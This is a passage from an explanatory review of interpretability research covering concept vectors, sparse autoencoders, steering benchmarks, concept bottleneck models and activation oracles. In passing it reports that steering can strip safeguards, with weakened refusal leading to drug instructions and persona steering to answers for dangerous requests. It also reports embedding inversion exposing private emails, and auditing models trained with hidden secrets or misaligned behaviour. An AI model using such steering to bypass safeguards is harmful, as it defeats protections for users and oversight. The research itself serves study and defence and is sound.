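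They also object that the shuffling correction deducts the most from models with the most complex representations, which can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. When they applied the correction at a fixed layer instead of to the best match, the trend kept its direction. The case against global convergence is therefore weaker than it looked, though that isn't evidence for convergence. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence that representations converge is "already overwhelming", but there is no consensus on what they converge to. "Overwhelming" seems fair for broad categories but much too strong for fine distinctions.

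### Comparisons with people

Two language models could agree perfectly with each other and still both differ from the woman with the novel. To compare a model with people, researchers need human judgements about the same items. One way to collect them is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three things and picks the one that fits least. Given the cat, the car and the lorry, most people would probably pick the cat. System A also picks the cat, because the car and the lorry are its closest pair. System D picks the lorry, because it compares only size, and the cat and the car are closest in size.

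Muttenthaler and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, used human similarity judgements to change vision models as well as to test them. People organise what they know at several levels, from breeds of dog up to living things, and the models had not learned all of these levels from ordinary training. The researchers trained one model to imitate human judgements and then used it to adjust the representations of other models. The adjusted models agreed better with people and also did better on several ordinary vision tasks.

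For language, the closest match to human representations comes from looking at individual neurons, the single numbers in a network's layers. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) collected 400 sentences about a concept such as "cat" and 1,000 about other concepts. They measured how well each neuron alone separated the two sets, and neurons that passed a threshold counted as experts on cats. The similarity of "cat" and "dog" was the number of neurons expert on both, divided by the number expert on at least one.

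The rank correlation between these similarities and human ratings of 1,000 word pairs was 0.70 for a model with 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers), 0.77 for one with a billion and 0.79 for one with 12 billion. Agreement between humans was 0.84. The usual method, comparing the models' embeddings of single words, reached 0.25 at best. A later version of the work, *ExpertLens* (2026), reports that the method matches agreement between humans and outperforms features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

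The overlap between sets of expert neurons also follows human categories. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons that were expert on all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also expert on "animal", compared with 8% or less in two control comparisons. The figure for sports was 76%.

These are strong results for everyday nouns, but they could also arise because the words appear together in text. As Fedzechkina and colleagues note, a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. Two concepts could share expert neurons because they turn up in the same sentences, and people may rate words as similar for much the same reason. If so, the overlap would show that the model and the raters link the same topics, but it would not show that they have the same concept of a cat. A comparison with human ratings also can't detect concepts that people lack, such as any that the chess program AlphaZero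 uses and human players don't.

### Translating from one model to another

If two models arrange concepts in similar ways, it should be possible to carry a concept from one to the other. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Atlas-Alignment* to avoid labelling every new model from scratch. Their "atlas" was a dictionary of about 16,000 features from one of Google's Gemma models, each described in words. They ran the same 500,000 passages of text through Gemma and a Llama model, and found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations. Using this rotation, a user can choose an atlas entry such as "chess-related terminology" and find the corresponding Llama neurons.

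The test used 454 Llama neurons with known meanings and checked whether the atlas led back to the right one. The score would be 1 if the right neuron always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. The rotation scored 0.97, while a linear map not restricted to rotations scored 0.03, close to the 0.015 for guessing. The 0.97 is probably a best case, because the test used only neurons whose descriptions had already proved reliable.

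Directing the model was harder. Puri and colleagues added translated concepts to Llama's activations and measured how much more often its output expressed the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. In the base model, the score was 33% at layer 30, close to the output, but only 7% at layer 3, where a random direction scored 3%. Yet the translation was about equally accurate at both layers, scoring 0.83 on a test of whether it picked out the right passages.

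Atlas-Alignment needs both models to read the same text, but vec2vec, the method introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not. It translates between models that turn a whole passage into one embedding, and it learns from a million passages for each model, with none in common. Training rewards translations that a second network can't tell from real embeddings of the target model, that return to the original when translated back, and that preserve the relationships between passages. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of several such parts of the training, the method stopped working.

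In the main test, vec2vec translated a passage's embedding from one model's space into another's, then looked for the nearest real embedding among 8,192 candidates. For most pairs of models, it found the right passage more than 90% of the time. This is probably the best evidence that separate text models share a geometry, because the method relied only on that shared geometry. It also creates a security problem, since someone who steals a database of embeddings, without the text or the model that made them, could translate them into the space of a model they do have and recover some of the content. For some pairs of models, this revealed information about 80% of a sample of 50 company emails.

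Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia passages, and it performed worse on text less like that material. On medical records, translations between one pair of models matched the right record 1% of the time, although their average similarity to the correct embedding was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. A translation can evidently land in the right region without identifying the right record. With CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72%. For one pair of text models, accuracy dropped from 92% to 1% when the researchers had only 10,000 embeddings from one model instead of a million. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

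### From similar geometry to shared concepts

System D agreed fairly well with system A because the vehicles among those four items happened to be bigger than the animals. Adding an elephant would lower the agreement, since A would put it with the cat and D would put it nearer the lorry. Similarity scores depend on the items tested, and any two properties that go together in those items will look like one property. This partly explains the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found in larger collections, because a small collection contained too few cars to show that the two models were sorting them differently.

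Even a direction that tracks the right concept may also track something else. In *Translating between Latent Spaces*, a 2022 research sprint under Wentworth, a team trained a small and a large network on pictures of clothing and looked for a direction that meant "taller shoe". They found one in both networks, but moving along it in the larger one also made the shoe brighter, and the team tried and failed to separate the two effects.

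A poor match doesn't prove that a concept is missing, either. A network can double one of its internal numbers and halve it in the next step, which changes the distances between its activations but not its answers. Shi and colleagues studied a simple network in which many such arrangements are equally good. They showed that the starting values could decide which arrangement a training run reached, and that more data did not bring two runs together but a penalty on large weights did. Runs that reach different arrangements still carry the same information, so a low similarity score between them would reflect how they were trained more than what they represent.

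Suppose a researcher collects replies to the woman's chapter and finds that a model groups the flattering ones together, much as she does. If the flattering replies are also the longest, a model that tracks length would produce the same grouping. The researcher can add short flattery and long, honest praise and check whether the match survives. A surviving match would rule out length, but not enthusiasm, exclamation marks or other features that tend to come with flattery. It also wouldn't show that the model uses the grouping. At layer 3, Llama matched the atlas's concepts well, but intervening on them hardly changed what it wrote.

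## Concepts as directions that can be measured and added

The expert neurons that Fedzechkina and colleagues matched to human concepts came from a steering technique, so the same parts of a network may be useful for both reading and changing a concept. The simplest translator built on this idea represents each concept by a single list of numbers, a *concept direction*. Comparing an activation with the direction shows how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation should make the concept stronger. In practice, a direction often works much better for one of these uses than for the other.

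### From examples to a vector

To find a direction for flattery, a researcher could collect replies that flatter the reader and replies that don't, run them through the model, and record the activation for each at one layer. Suppose each activation has only three numbers. Two flattering replies give (3, 0, 4) and (5, 2, 2), and two plain ones give (1, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 0). None of the three numbers separates the groups on its own. For example, the first number is 3 for one reply in each group.

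She then averages each group and subtracts. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), writes this *difference of means* as

d = (1/|H₁|) Σ h − (1/|H₀|) Σ h

where the first sum runs over H₁, the activations with the concept, and the second over H₀, those without it. The flattering replies average (4, 1, 3) and the plain ones (2, 2, 1), so d is (2, −1, 2). Dividing by its length, which is 3, gives a vector of length 1: v = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

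An activation's score is its dot product with v, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The flattering replies score 4.7 and 4.0 and the plain ones 1.7 and 1.0, so the score separates the two groups, which no single entry of the activations could do. If the woman's page of praise gives the activation (4, 2, 3), its score is (8 − 2 + 6) / 3 = 4, the same as one of the flattering replies.

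To make the model less flattering, the researcher changes the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

With α = −3, the activation becomes (2, 3, 1), which scores 1, as low as the plainest example. Because v has length 1, the score always changes by α. A steering program makes this change at each token, often at many layers. The new score is certain, but whether the reply becomes less flattering depends on how later layers process the changed activation.

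A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. The commonest kind computes

P(flattery) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labelled examples. Like v, the list w is a direction, but training chooses it only for how well it separates the examples.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, 2026) describes probes that extend a weighted sum with a series of increasingly complex terms. A developer can compute more terms for a stronger check, or save the extra computation for ambiguous cases. On a benchmark of harmful prompts, using four models with up to 30 billion parameters, these probes matched or beat small neural networks of the same size. Because the extra terms don't reduce to one direction, these probes are easier to use for monitoring than for steering.

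### Recursive Feature Machines

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of concept vectors in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published in February 2026. They looked for 512 concepts in three Llama models and ran some experiments on other models. The concepts were fears (for example, of marriage or buttons), experts, moods, fondness for particular places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

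The training examples are pairs of prompt sets. Both ask for thoughts on statements like "Life is what you make of it", but one set begins with an instruction such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. A *Recursive Feature Machine* (RFM) then learns to tell the two sets apart from the model's activations. It starts with a predictor that judges a new activation x by its similarity to each labelled one:

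f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K is large when two activations are close together, and fitting the labels sets the weights cᵢ. At each labelled activation, the method computes the gradient ∇f, the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction fastest. It multiplies each gradient by itself to get a square table of numbers, and averages the tables:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

G records which combinations of numbers the predictor is most sensitive to. The method stretches the activations along those combinations, fits the predictor again, and repeats both steps, eight times in the first version of the work. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of G, the direction that accounts for the most sensitivity. If most gradients in the three-number example pointed roughly along (2, −1, 2), the RFM vector would be close to the difference of means.

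The two methods can also give different results. Suppose the first number is 2 in every plain reply, but 0 in half of the flattering replies and 4 in the other half. Both groups average 2, so subtracting the averages gives zero, although the first number predicts flattery perfectly. The gradients on the two sides of 2 point in opposite directions, but multiplying each by itself removes the sign, so G still identifies the first number. Adding such a vector would steer poorly, since it would raise flattery in some replies and lower it in others.

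For monitoring, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a predictor at every layer and another to combine the layers' scores. At detecting hallucinations and toxic content, this was more accurate than having a language model judge the text directly. For steering, they added each layer's vector to that layer's output. They had to search for a strength α that worked, because α has no standard unit. To turn Python programs into JavaScript, they tried values from 0.4 to 0.8 on a Llama model and from 4 to 9 on a Gemma model. They could also add two vectors at once, for example to get answers that were both poetic and dishonest.

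UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that the vectors transferred between human languages, and that the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. Finding and steering a concept required fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude. Weakening the direction for refusal made one model give instructions for using cocaine.

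How often steering works depends heavily on details of the extraction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, retested the same 512 concepts and found that the earlier set-up steered 49.3% of them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That set-up always took the activation at one of the formatting tokens in the header that marks the start of the model's turn. Switching from the token that closes the header to the one that opens it raised the success rate for fears from 10% to 75%, but lowered it for moods from 99% to 73%.

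Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose the token separately at each layer, using the one with the highest attention to the concept instruction, which raised the rate to 78.2%. They also replaced yes-or-no labels with graded ones, which can reflect that an instruction to be afraid of snakes changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" With these changes and a way of choosing which layers to steer, steering worked for about 95% of the concepts. So a model may have a concept even when a vector fails to steer it.

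### Dictionaries of directions

So far the researcher has needed to know which concept she wanted before she could collect examples of it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds the directions first and leaves the naming until afterwards. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few dictionary items:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the dictionary item, and fᵢ is how strongly the item is present. The encoder vector eᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c come from training, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training makes this quantity small:

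‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction of the activation and the second penalises using many items, with λ setting the balance between them.

Take the two-number network from the discussion of superposition, which represented flattery as (1, 0), politeness as (−0.5, 0.87) and cookery as (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these three items, uses the same vectors for encoding, and has all its constants set to zero. For the activation (1, 0), the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ReLU leaves only flattery, at the right strength. If flattery and politeness occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE picks out the right two items but at half their strength, so its reconstruction is half the size it should be.

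An item starts without a label, so researchers usually collect the passages where it is strongest and have a language model describe what they have in common. A user can then search the labels for a concept and add the matching item's vector. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* used this method to try to give an 8-billion-parameter Llama model an obsession with the Eiffel Tower, which proved harder than it sounds.

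Many items never get a useful label. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to use a dictionary of 65,536 items from a Gemma model as a vocabulary for controlling a new model. They dropped items that appeared in almost no passages or in more than half of them, and had a language model judge the quality of the rest from their descriptions and strongest examples. This left 16,261 items, about a quarter.

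The surviving items overlapped. One concept can split into several items, and a specific item can absorb part of a general one. For example, an item for flattery might stay at zero on flattering remarks about poetry because an item for praise of poems already covers them. Castillo and colleagues merged near-synonyms, grouped related items, and chose the groups that best covered their text, leaving 844 units.

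The labels were a poor guide to steering even after this tidying. Castillo and colleagues built a vector by matching a one-sentence description of a target behaviour against the labels, then compared it with a vector fitted to example texts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.03. A correction trained on other concepts raised it to 0.41. A label based on the text where a unit is active is not enough to predict how the unit will affect the output.

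Coverage can fail too, as it did for refusal in the dictionaries learned from general text.

### Steering compared with prompting

A user can already type "Don't flatter me", so a vector is useful to her only if it does something an instruction can't. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared vectors with instructions on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the detection task, each method had to identify which texts contained a concept. In the steering task, it had to make the model express the concept while answering an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero.

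| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder item | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning, which retrains the model on examples of the concept, steered better than any of the vectors in the table but worse than prompting. The linear probe tied for best at detection but came last at steering.

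Later work has made dictionaries look better without much changing the ranking of methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because of how it selected and labelled dictionary items. With a supervised procedure for both steps, SAEs came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that had scored below prompting. But the procedure loses some of the appeal of dictionaries, which was that they didn't require labelled examples.

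*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) also found that prompting did better overall than intervening on activations, which often made the text less coherent. The paper proposed judging interpretability methods by whether people can use them to intervene. Someone translates an activation into readable features, changes a feature, and translates the result back. The paper measured how often the change had the intended effect and how much coherence the text lost as the change got stronger. Methods that translate activations into the model's own vocabulary, like the display in PatchLens, did better than SAEs and probes at simple, concrete changes.

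*Mind the Coherence Gap* reports a small test of an automatic steering tool from the company Goodfire on two Llama models. The tool lowered coherence by about 0.6 points, and the models still expressed the target behaviour too weakly. Combining the tool with a prompt worked better than using it alone.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

A simple example helps explain the probe's result on AxBench. Suppose a representation has three numbers. The first is flattery plus the length of the reply, the second is length alone, and the third is irrelevant. A high first number could come from a flattering reply or a long one. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel out length, so its direction is (1, −1, 0).

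Adding that direction to an activation raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1. In this code, that makes the reply two units more flattering but also one unit shorter, although the intervention was meant to change only flattery. The direction that changes flattery alone is (1, 0, 0), which is a worse detector. The difference of means gives this direction if the flattering and plain examples have the same average length. If the flattering examples were longer, it would pick up some length as well. This is probably part of why the difference of means beat the probe at steering, though neither did well.

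A probe can also detect something that the model doesn't use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe shows only that information can be decoded from the activations. If some activations happen to track exclamation marks, a probe for flattery may rely on them, but changing them may have no effect on how much praise the model gives. The translated concepts in Atlas-Alignment had a similar problem at an early layer of Llama.

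Later processing can also undo an intervention's effect. McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards the topic of body positions while it answered a maths question. The model could correct itself and return to the question, and they linked this to SAE items that respond when a text goes off topic. They didn't test harmful topics, so it isn't clear whether the same mechanism would resist those. Increasing α to overcome the resistance risks making the text incoherent.

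Some researchers now test control separately from detection. *ObserverBench* (2026) starts with an estimate of what a model represents and checks whether acting on the estimate leads to better interventions. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six tests. For flattery, they would ask:

- whether the intervention can reach the desired level of flattery at all
- whether reversing its sign reverses the effect
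- whether the effect grows steadily with strength
- whether feedback on the output can guide the strength towards a chosen level
- whether other behaviour, such as courtesy, stays the same
- whether the same intervention works on new chapters.

Most of the scores above come from tests of the first and last of these, with some attention to fluency.

### Building the concepts in

All the methods so far look for concepts in a model after training. A *concept bottleneck model* instead passes its predictions through named concepts from the start. In the original version, the input x produces a list of concept strengths c, and the output y depends only on that list:

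x → c → y

No list of concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so later versions add an unnamed channel for the remainder. Guide Labs, an AI company, used this design for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to fill in masked words rather than only to predict the next one. Between its layers and its output, Madsen and colleagues inserted a module that makes the score of each possible word a sum:

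score(y) = Σₖ cₖ (eₖ · W_y) + r_y

Here cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is its vector, W_y is the output vector for the word y, and r_y is the part of the score that doesn't come from the named concepts. If flattery has a strength of 2 and its vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the output vector for "brilliant", flattery adds exactly 3 to the score of "brilliant", and setting its strength to zero removes that 3.

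The sum is exact, but the concept labelled "flattery" may not match what a reader means by the word, or capture all of the model's flattery. A concept labelled "enthusiasm", or the unnamed remainder, could still make the model more likely to write "brilliant".

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a stricter test. A model is interpretable to a person if translating its output into human terms gives the same answer the person would reach from a translated version of the input. Checking this for every input is impractical, since 100 yes-or-no features already allow about 10³⁰ different inputs. A small set of concepts makes the check much more feasible, provided that each concept's name covers the cases a person would apply it to.

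Madsen and colleagues had to label the training text before training the model. They extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens. The concept module takes up 4% of the model's parameters, and they estimate it would take up less than 1% in the largest models.

In models trained at many sizes, with and without the module, adding it reduced ability by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of their output through the named ones. These results count against the common assumption that a readable model must be weak,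 although the figures leave out the work of choosing and labelling the concepts.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested Guide Labs' model on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, again with a language model as judge. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen presented the harmonic mean of the two steered scores, 0.997, as evidence that control did not seriously damage the text. The quality scores exceed 1, so 1 is not the top of the scale and 0.997 is not necessarily a near-perfect result. The test compared steering only with no steering, so it doesn't show whether a good prompt or a plain difference of means would have done as well.

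Builders of a named-concept model may also have to train it again if they later want to control something that isn't among its concepts. Castillo and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using their 844 units, which together cover 7,208 dictionary items, as a general vocabulary for describing almost any target. Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives the units through a separate channel that its text stream can read but not change.

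They explain the reason for the separate channel with a formula. Suppose f is the kind of text that should come next. An ordinary language model has to guess f from the context, so its prediction for the next word is in effect

P(word | context) = Σ_f P(word | context, f) × P(f | context)

The writer of the context can shift the last term. For example, a long message about the years the woman spent on her novel might make gushing praise a more likely kind of reply. If f is supplied through a separate channel, the guess is no longer needed and the context has less influence over f.

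During training, Castillo and colleagues identified which units were active in each upcoming stretch of text and supplied them to the model. Because the units carried information about what came next, the model learned to rely on them. The researchers also spliced together pieces of text, which made the preceding words less useful for prediction and the units more useful. After training, a person can set the units, and otherwise the model predicts them.

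Mancelle-3B could be steered about as well as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a conventional model of similar size, and was much more resistant to prompts an attacker wrote to counteract the steering, though it was trained on less than 5% as many tokens. A smaller version, with 400 million parameters, also beat a conventional model of the same size that Castillo and colleagues had trained in the same way, which is better evidence that the separate channel made the difference. AxBench could not show this resistance to attack because it did not include prompts that opposed the steering instruction. However, the attackers controlled only the model's input, and someone able to alter its weights would have other ways to attack it. The woman would also need to describe unearned praise as some mixture of the 844 units, and the labels alone would not help her much.

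## Asking questions about activations in plain language

The woman with the novel would not need to describe unearned praise as a mixture of units if she could ask in English, "Is the model praising this chapter more than it deserves?" A probe tests only for what its builder chose, and a dictionary has a fixed list of items. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) therefore trains a language model to take another model's activations and any question about them as input, and to write an answer. The task is also called LatentQA, short for question answering about latents, which here means activations. The model being read is the *target model*, and the model that answers is the *decoder*.

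### Making the questions and answers

Training a decoder requires activations paired with questions and correct answers, but nobody can look at an activation and write down what it represents. So Pan and colleagues set up conversations in which they already know how the model should behave. They put an instruction, the *control*, before an ordinary message, the *stimulus*. With the control "Imagine you are a pirate" and the stimulus "What color is the sky?", the reply might be "It be blue, matey". A stronger language model then writes questions and answers about the conversation, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". Without a control, most messages produce a reply in the model's default style, which leaves little to ask about.

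If the decoder receives the activations for the word "pirate", it can recover the word without learning to read anything subtler. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes leave out the control's activations and supply only those for "What color is the sky?" These still reflect the control, because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones.

Some of the questions go well beyond the text. In an example from the first version of the work by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), the control calls for a brief sense of triumphant hubris, and the user is hesitating over some ambitious goals. The question is how the model would talk about past difficulties, which nobody has mentioned, and the answer is that it would recount them with an air of superiority and ease. A language model inferred this answer from the control without access to the activations, so the activations may not contain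 it. The full set has 16,732 examples.

### One formula for reading and steering

The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. In the main experiments, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Pan and colleagues take the activations from layer 15 and insert them at the very start of the decoder. They chose the middle of the target because representations there are richest in meaning, and the start of the decoder because that leaves it the most layers for processing them. Training then adjusts the decoder to raise

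log P(answer | A, question)

where A stands for the inserted activations.

The same quantity can steer the target model. Training keeps A fixed and changes the decoder. Steering keeps the decoder fixed and changes A, in small steps of size η:

A ← A + η ∇ log P(answer | A, question)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to A. To reduce flattery, a user could choose the question "Is the assistant flattering the user?" and the answer "No". Each step then moves the activations in a direction that makes the decoder more likely to answer "No". In practice, Pan and colleagues pass the gradient back to the target model's weights and update those. The updates remove flattery only as far as the decoder can detect it.

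Steering reduced the target model's bias only slightly. In a test with pairs of sentences, one of which contained a stereotype, the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 64.3% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. Steering lowered this to 60.9%, while telling the model to be unbiased raised it to 67.9%. Steering can also remove a model's safeguards, and this effect was much larger. When steered towards the personas of a rogue biologist, hacker and chemist, the model gave harmful answers to all 30 dangerous requests, and it had given none when asked directly.

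To test how well a decoder could read activations, Pan and colleagues told the target model to play one of 25 scientists and gave the decoder only the activations from the user's messages. The decoder identified the right scientist 92% of the time, but only 12% of the time when the target and decoder each had a billion parameters. It also did better than GPT-4, which read the whole conversation except the hidden instruction. For example, a model playing Claude Shannon wrote a sentence about a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing just as well, but the decoder's answer named information theory.

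### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked whether broader training would let a decoder answer questions very unlike those it was trained on. They trained it on about a million examples. Some came from Pan and colleagues' questions about hidden instructions, and others from seven existing classification datasets, which the team converted into yes-or-no questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

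About 60% of the examples came from a task that needs no labelled answers. The oracle receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens of some text and has to predict up to 20 of the tokens just before or just after them. Researchers can make as many of these examples as they like, from any text.

Adding each kind of data generally helped, and the full mixture did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Karvonen and colleagues also compared two training sets of 400,000 examples, one with the prediction task and one without. The set with the task did better on most tests, even though it contained far fewer direct questions and answers. Training on the full million examples did better still, so variety and quantity both seem to matter.

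### One query from start to finish

One of the tests uses models trained to play Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", but never writes it. A researcher sends the model a message such as "Hint me" and stops it before it replies. She then records the activation v halfway through the model's layers, at the token that opens its turn.

She then writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the number of the layer that v came from, a question mark as a placeholder, and the question "What is the secret word?" The oracle processes this prompt as ordinary text through its first two layers, which give the placeholder an activation of its own, h. The program then changes h to

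h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (80, −60), which has length 100. Dividing v by its length gives (0.8, −0.6), multiplying by 5 gives (4, −3), and adding h gives (7, 1). The oracle receives the direction of v but not its length, so activations from any layer arrive on the same scale. Karvonen and colleagues add to h because replacing it made the activations grow excessively during training.

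In the remaining layers, attention lets the tokens of the question use information from h′. The oracle then writes its answer one token at a time, and if the query works, the answer is "tree". In the scored tests, Karvonen and colleagues supplied the activations for the whole message, with one placeholder for each activation.

| Task | What the oracle has to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word the model hints at but never writes | 21% correct, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
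| User gender | The gender that the model's replies assume the user has | Better than every earlier interpretability tool |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction that the model follows without mentioning it | 59% correct, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
| Emergent misalignment | The kind of bad advice a model learned to give, such as risky investments | About 2 out of 5, level with the best earlier tool |

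According to Anthropic's summary of the work, prompting the target model did better than the oracle on the secret side constraint. Earlier interpretability tools often needed separate tuning for each task, while the oracle needed only a question. Its training also included no activations from the altered models. But each altered model had one narrow behaviour added, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that realistic training changes a model in many ways at once.

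### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Suppose an oracle reports that the chatbot represents the woman as a beginner. The oracle may have read that representation from the chatbot's activations, or it may have used the activations to reconstruct what she wrote and inferred from the text that she is a beginner. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) calls information *privileged* if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

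Li and colleagues began with a benchmark of simple facts on which Pan and colleagues' decoder had beaten linear probes by 32 percentage points. The target model reads a phrase about, say, Italy, and the decoder has to name the currency from the model's activations. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the phrase and the question as text, without the activations. It scored 0.64 on average, the same as the trained decoder. With a different family of model, the text-only version scored 0.68 and the decoder 0.61. Success on this benchmark therefore shows that the activations still identify Italy, but not that they contain the euro.

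A decoder could reach such scores through *text inversion*, reconstructing the input from the activations and answering from the reconstruction. To check that this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input and gave its output to a model that received no activations. With activations for every token, this two-step method matched the decoder on most of the six kinds of fact.

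Li and colleagues then trained the target model on biographies of invented people, which they did not show to the decoder, so that a correct answer would have to come from the activations. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the decoder gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the decoder's answers matched the facts as they were before shuffling better than the shuffled facts the target had learned. When they also invented the countries, foods and sports, the decoder got nothing right.

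In the most telling test, Li and colleagues reversed the roles by teaching the decoder the invented facts and giving it activations from a target model that had never learned them. A faithful decoder would have scored zero, but theirs scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question, so it must have recognised the names and supplied the facts from its own training.

Anthropic describes a subtler version of the problem. A model may register several clues about a user without ever combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess where users come from could combine the clues itself and answer correctly, but its answer would misdescribe what the model had concluded. As with the human simulator, correct answers alone don't show how the oracle reached them.

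However, when Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with made-up people, their oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, against 5% for an untrained copy. That gain is small, though the target models themselves did not know the facts reliably. Taboo gives stronger evidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out that without activations the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. All four oracles they tested beat that limit. Oracles can evidently read something that isn't in the text, at least when the target model has been trained to keep a single secret.

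### Vague, overconfident and sensitive to wording

Researchers who tried the released oracles on safety tasks in early 2026 found them hard to use. About half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, according to Torrielli and colleagues' summary. For example, "the model is reconsidering its approach" would fit almost any piece of reasoning.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace part of the vagueness to the LatentQA examples. Many of the answers, probably including the one about past difficulties, are hard to retrieve from the activations, so training can reward a plausible guess. To replace these examples, they split a model's written reasoning in two and chose questions about the second part that the first part's activations might answer but its words would not.

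This change alone raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Together with several other changes, such as supplying activations from five layers, it raised the score to 0.435. The new oracles were more specific and made fewer things up, but Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal. They expect that training an oracle from a natural language autoencoder will work better. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

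An oracle's wrong answers usually sound as confident as its right ones. Torrielli and colleagues asked their oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. One wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed was a much better measure of confidence. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave both a right and a wrong answer a rating of 100, but the agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

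When Torrielli and colleagues scored each of the 20 possible words directly instead of using free-text answers, accuracy rose for every oracle, in one case from 22% to 59%. Generic words such as "secret" and "password" had been displacing the right word in the free-text answers. This method requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal can't provide.

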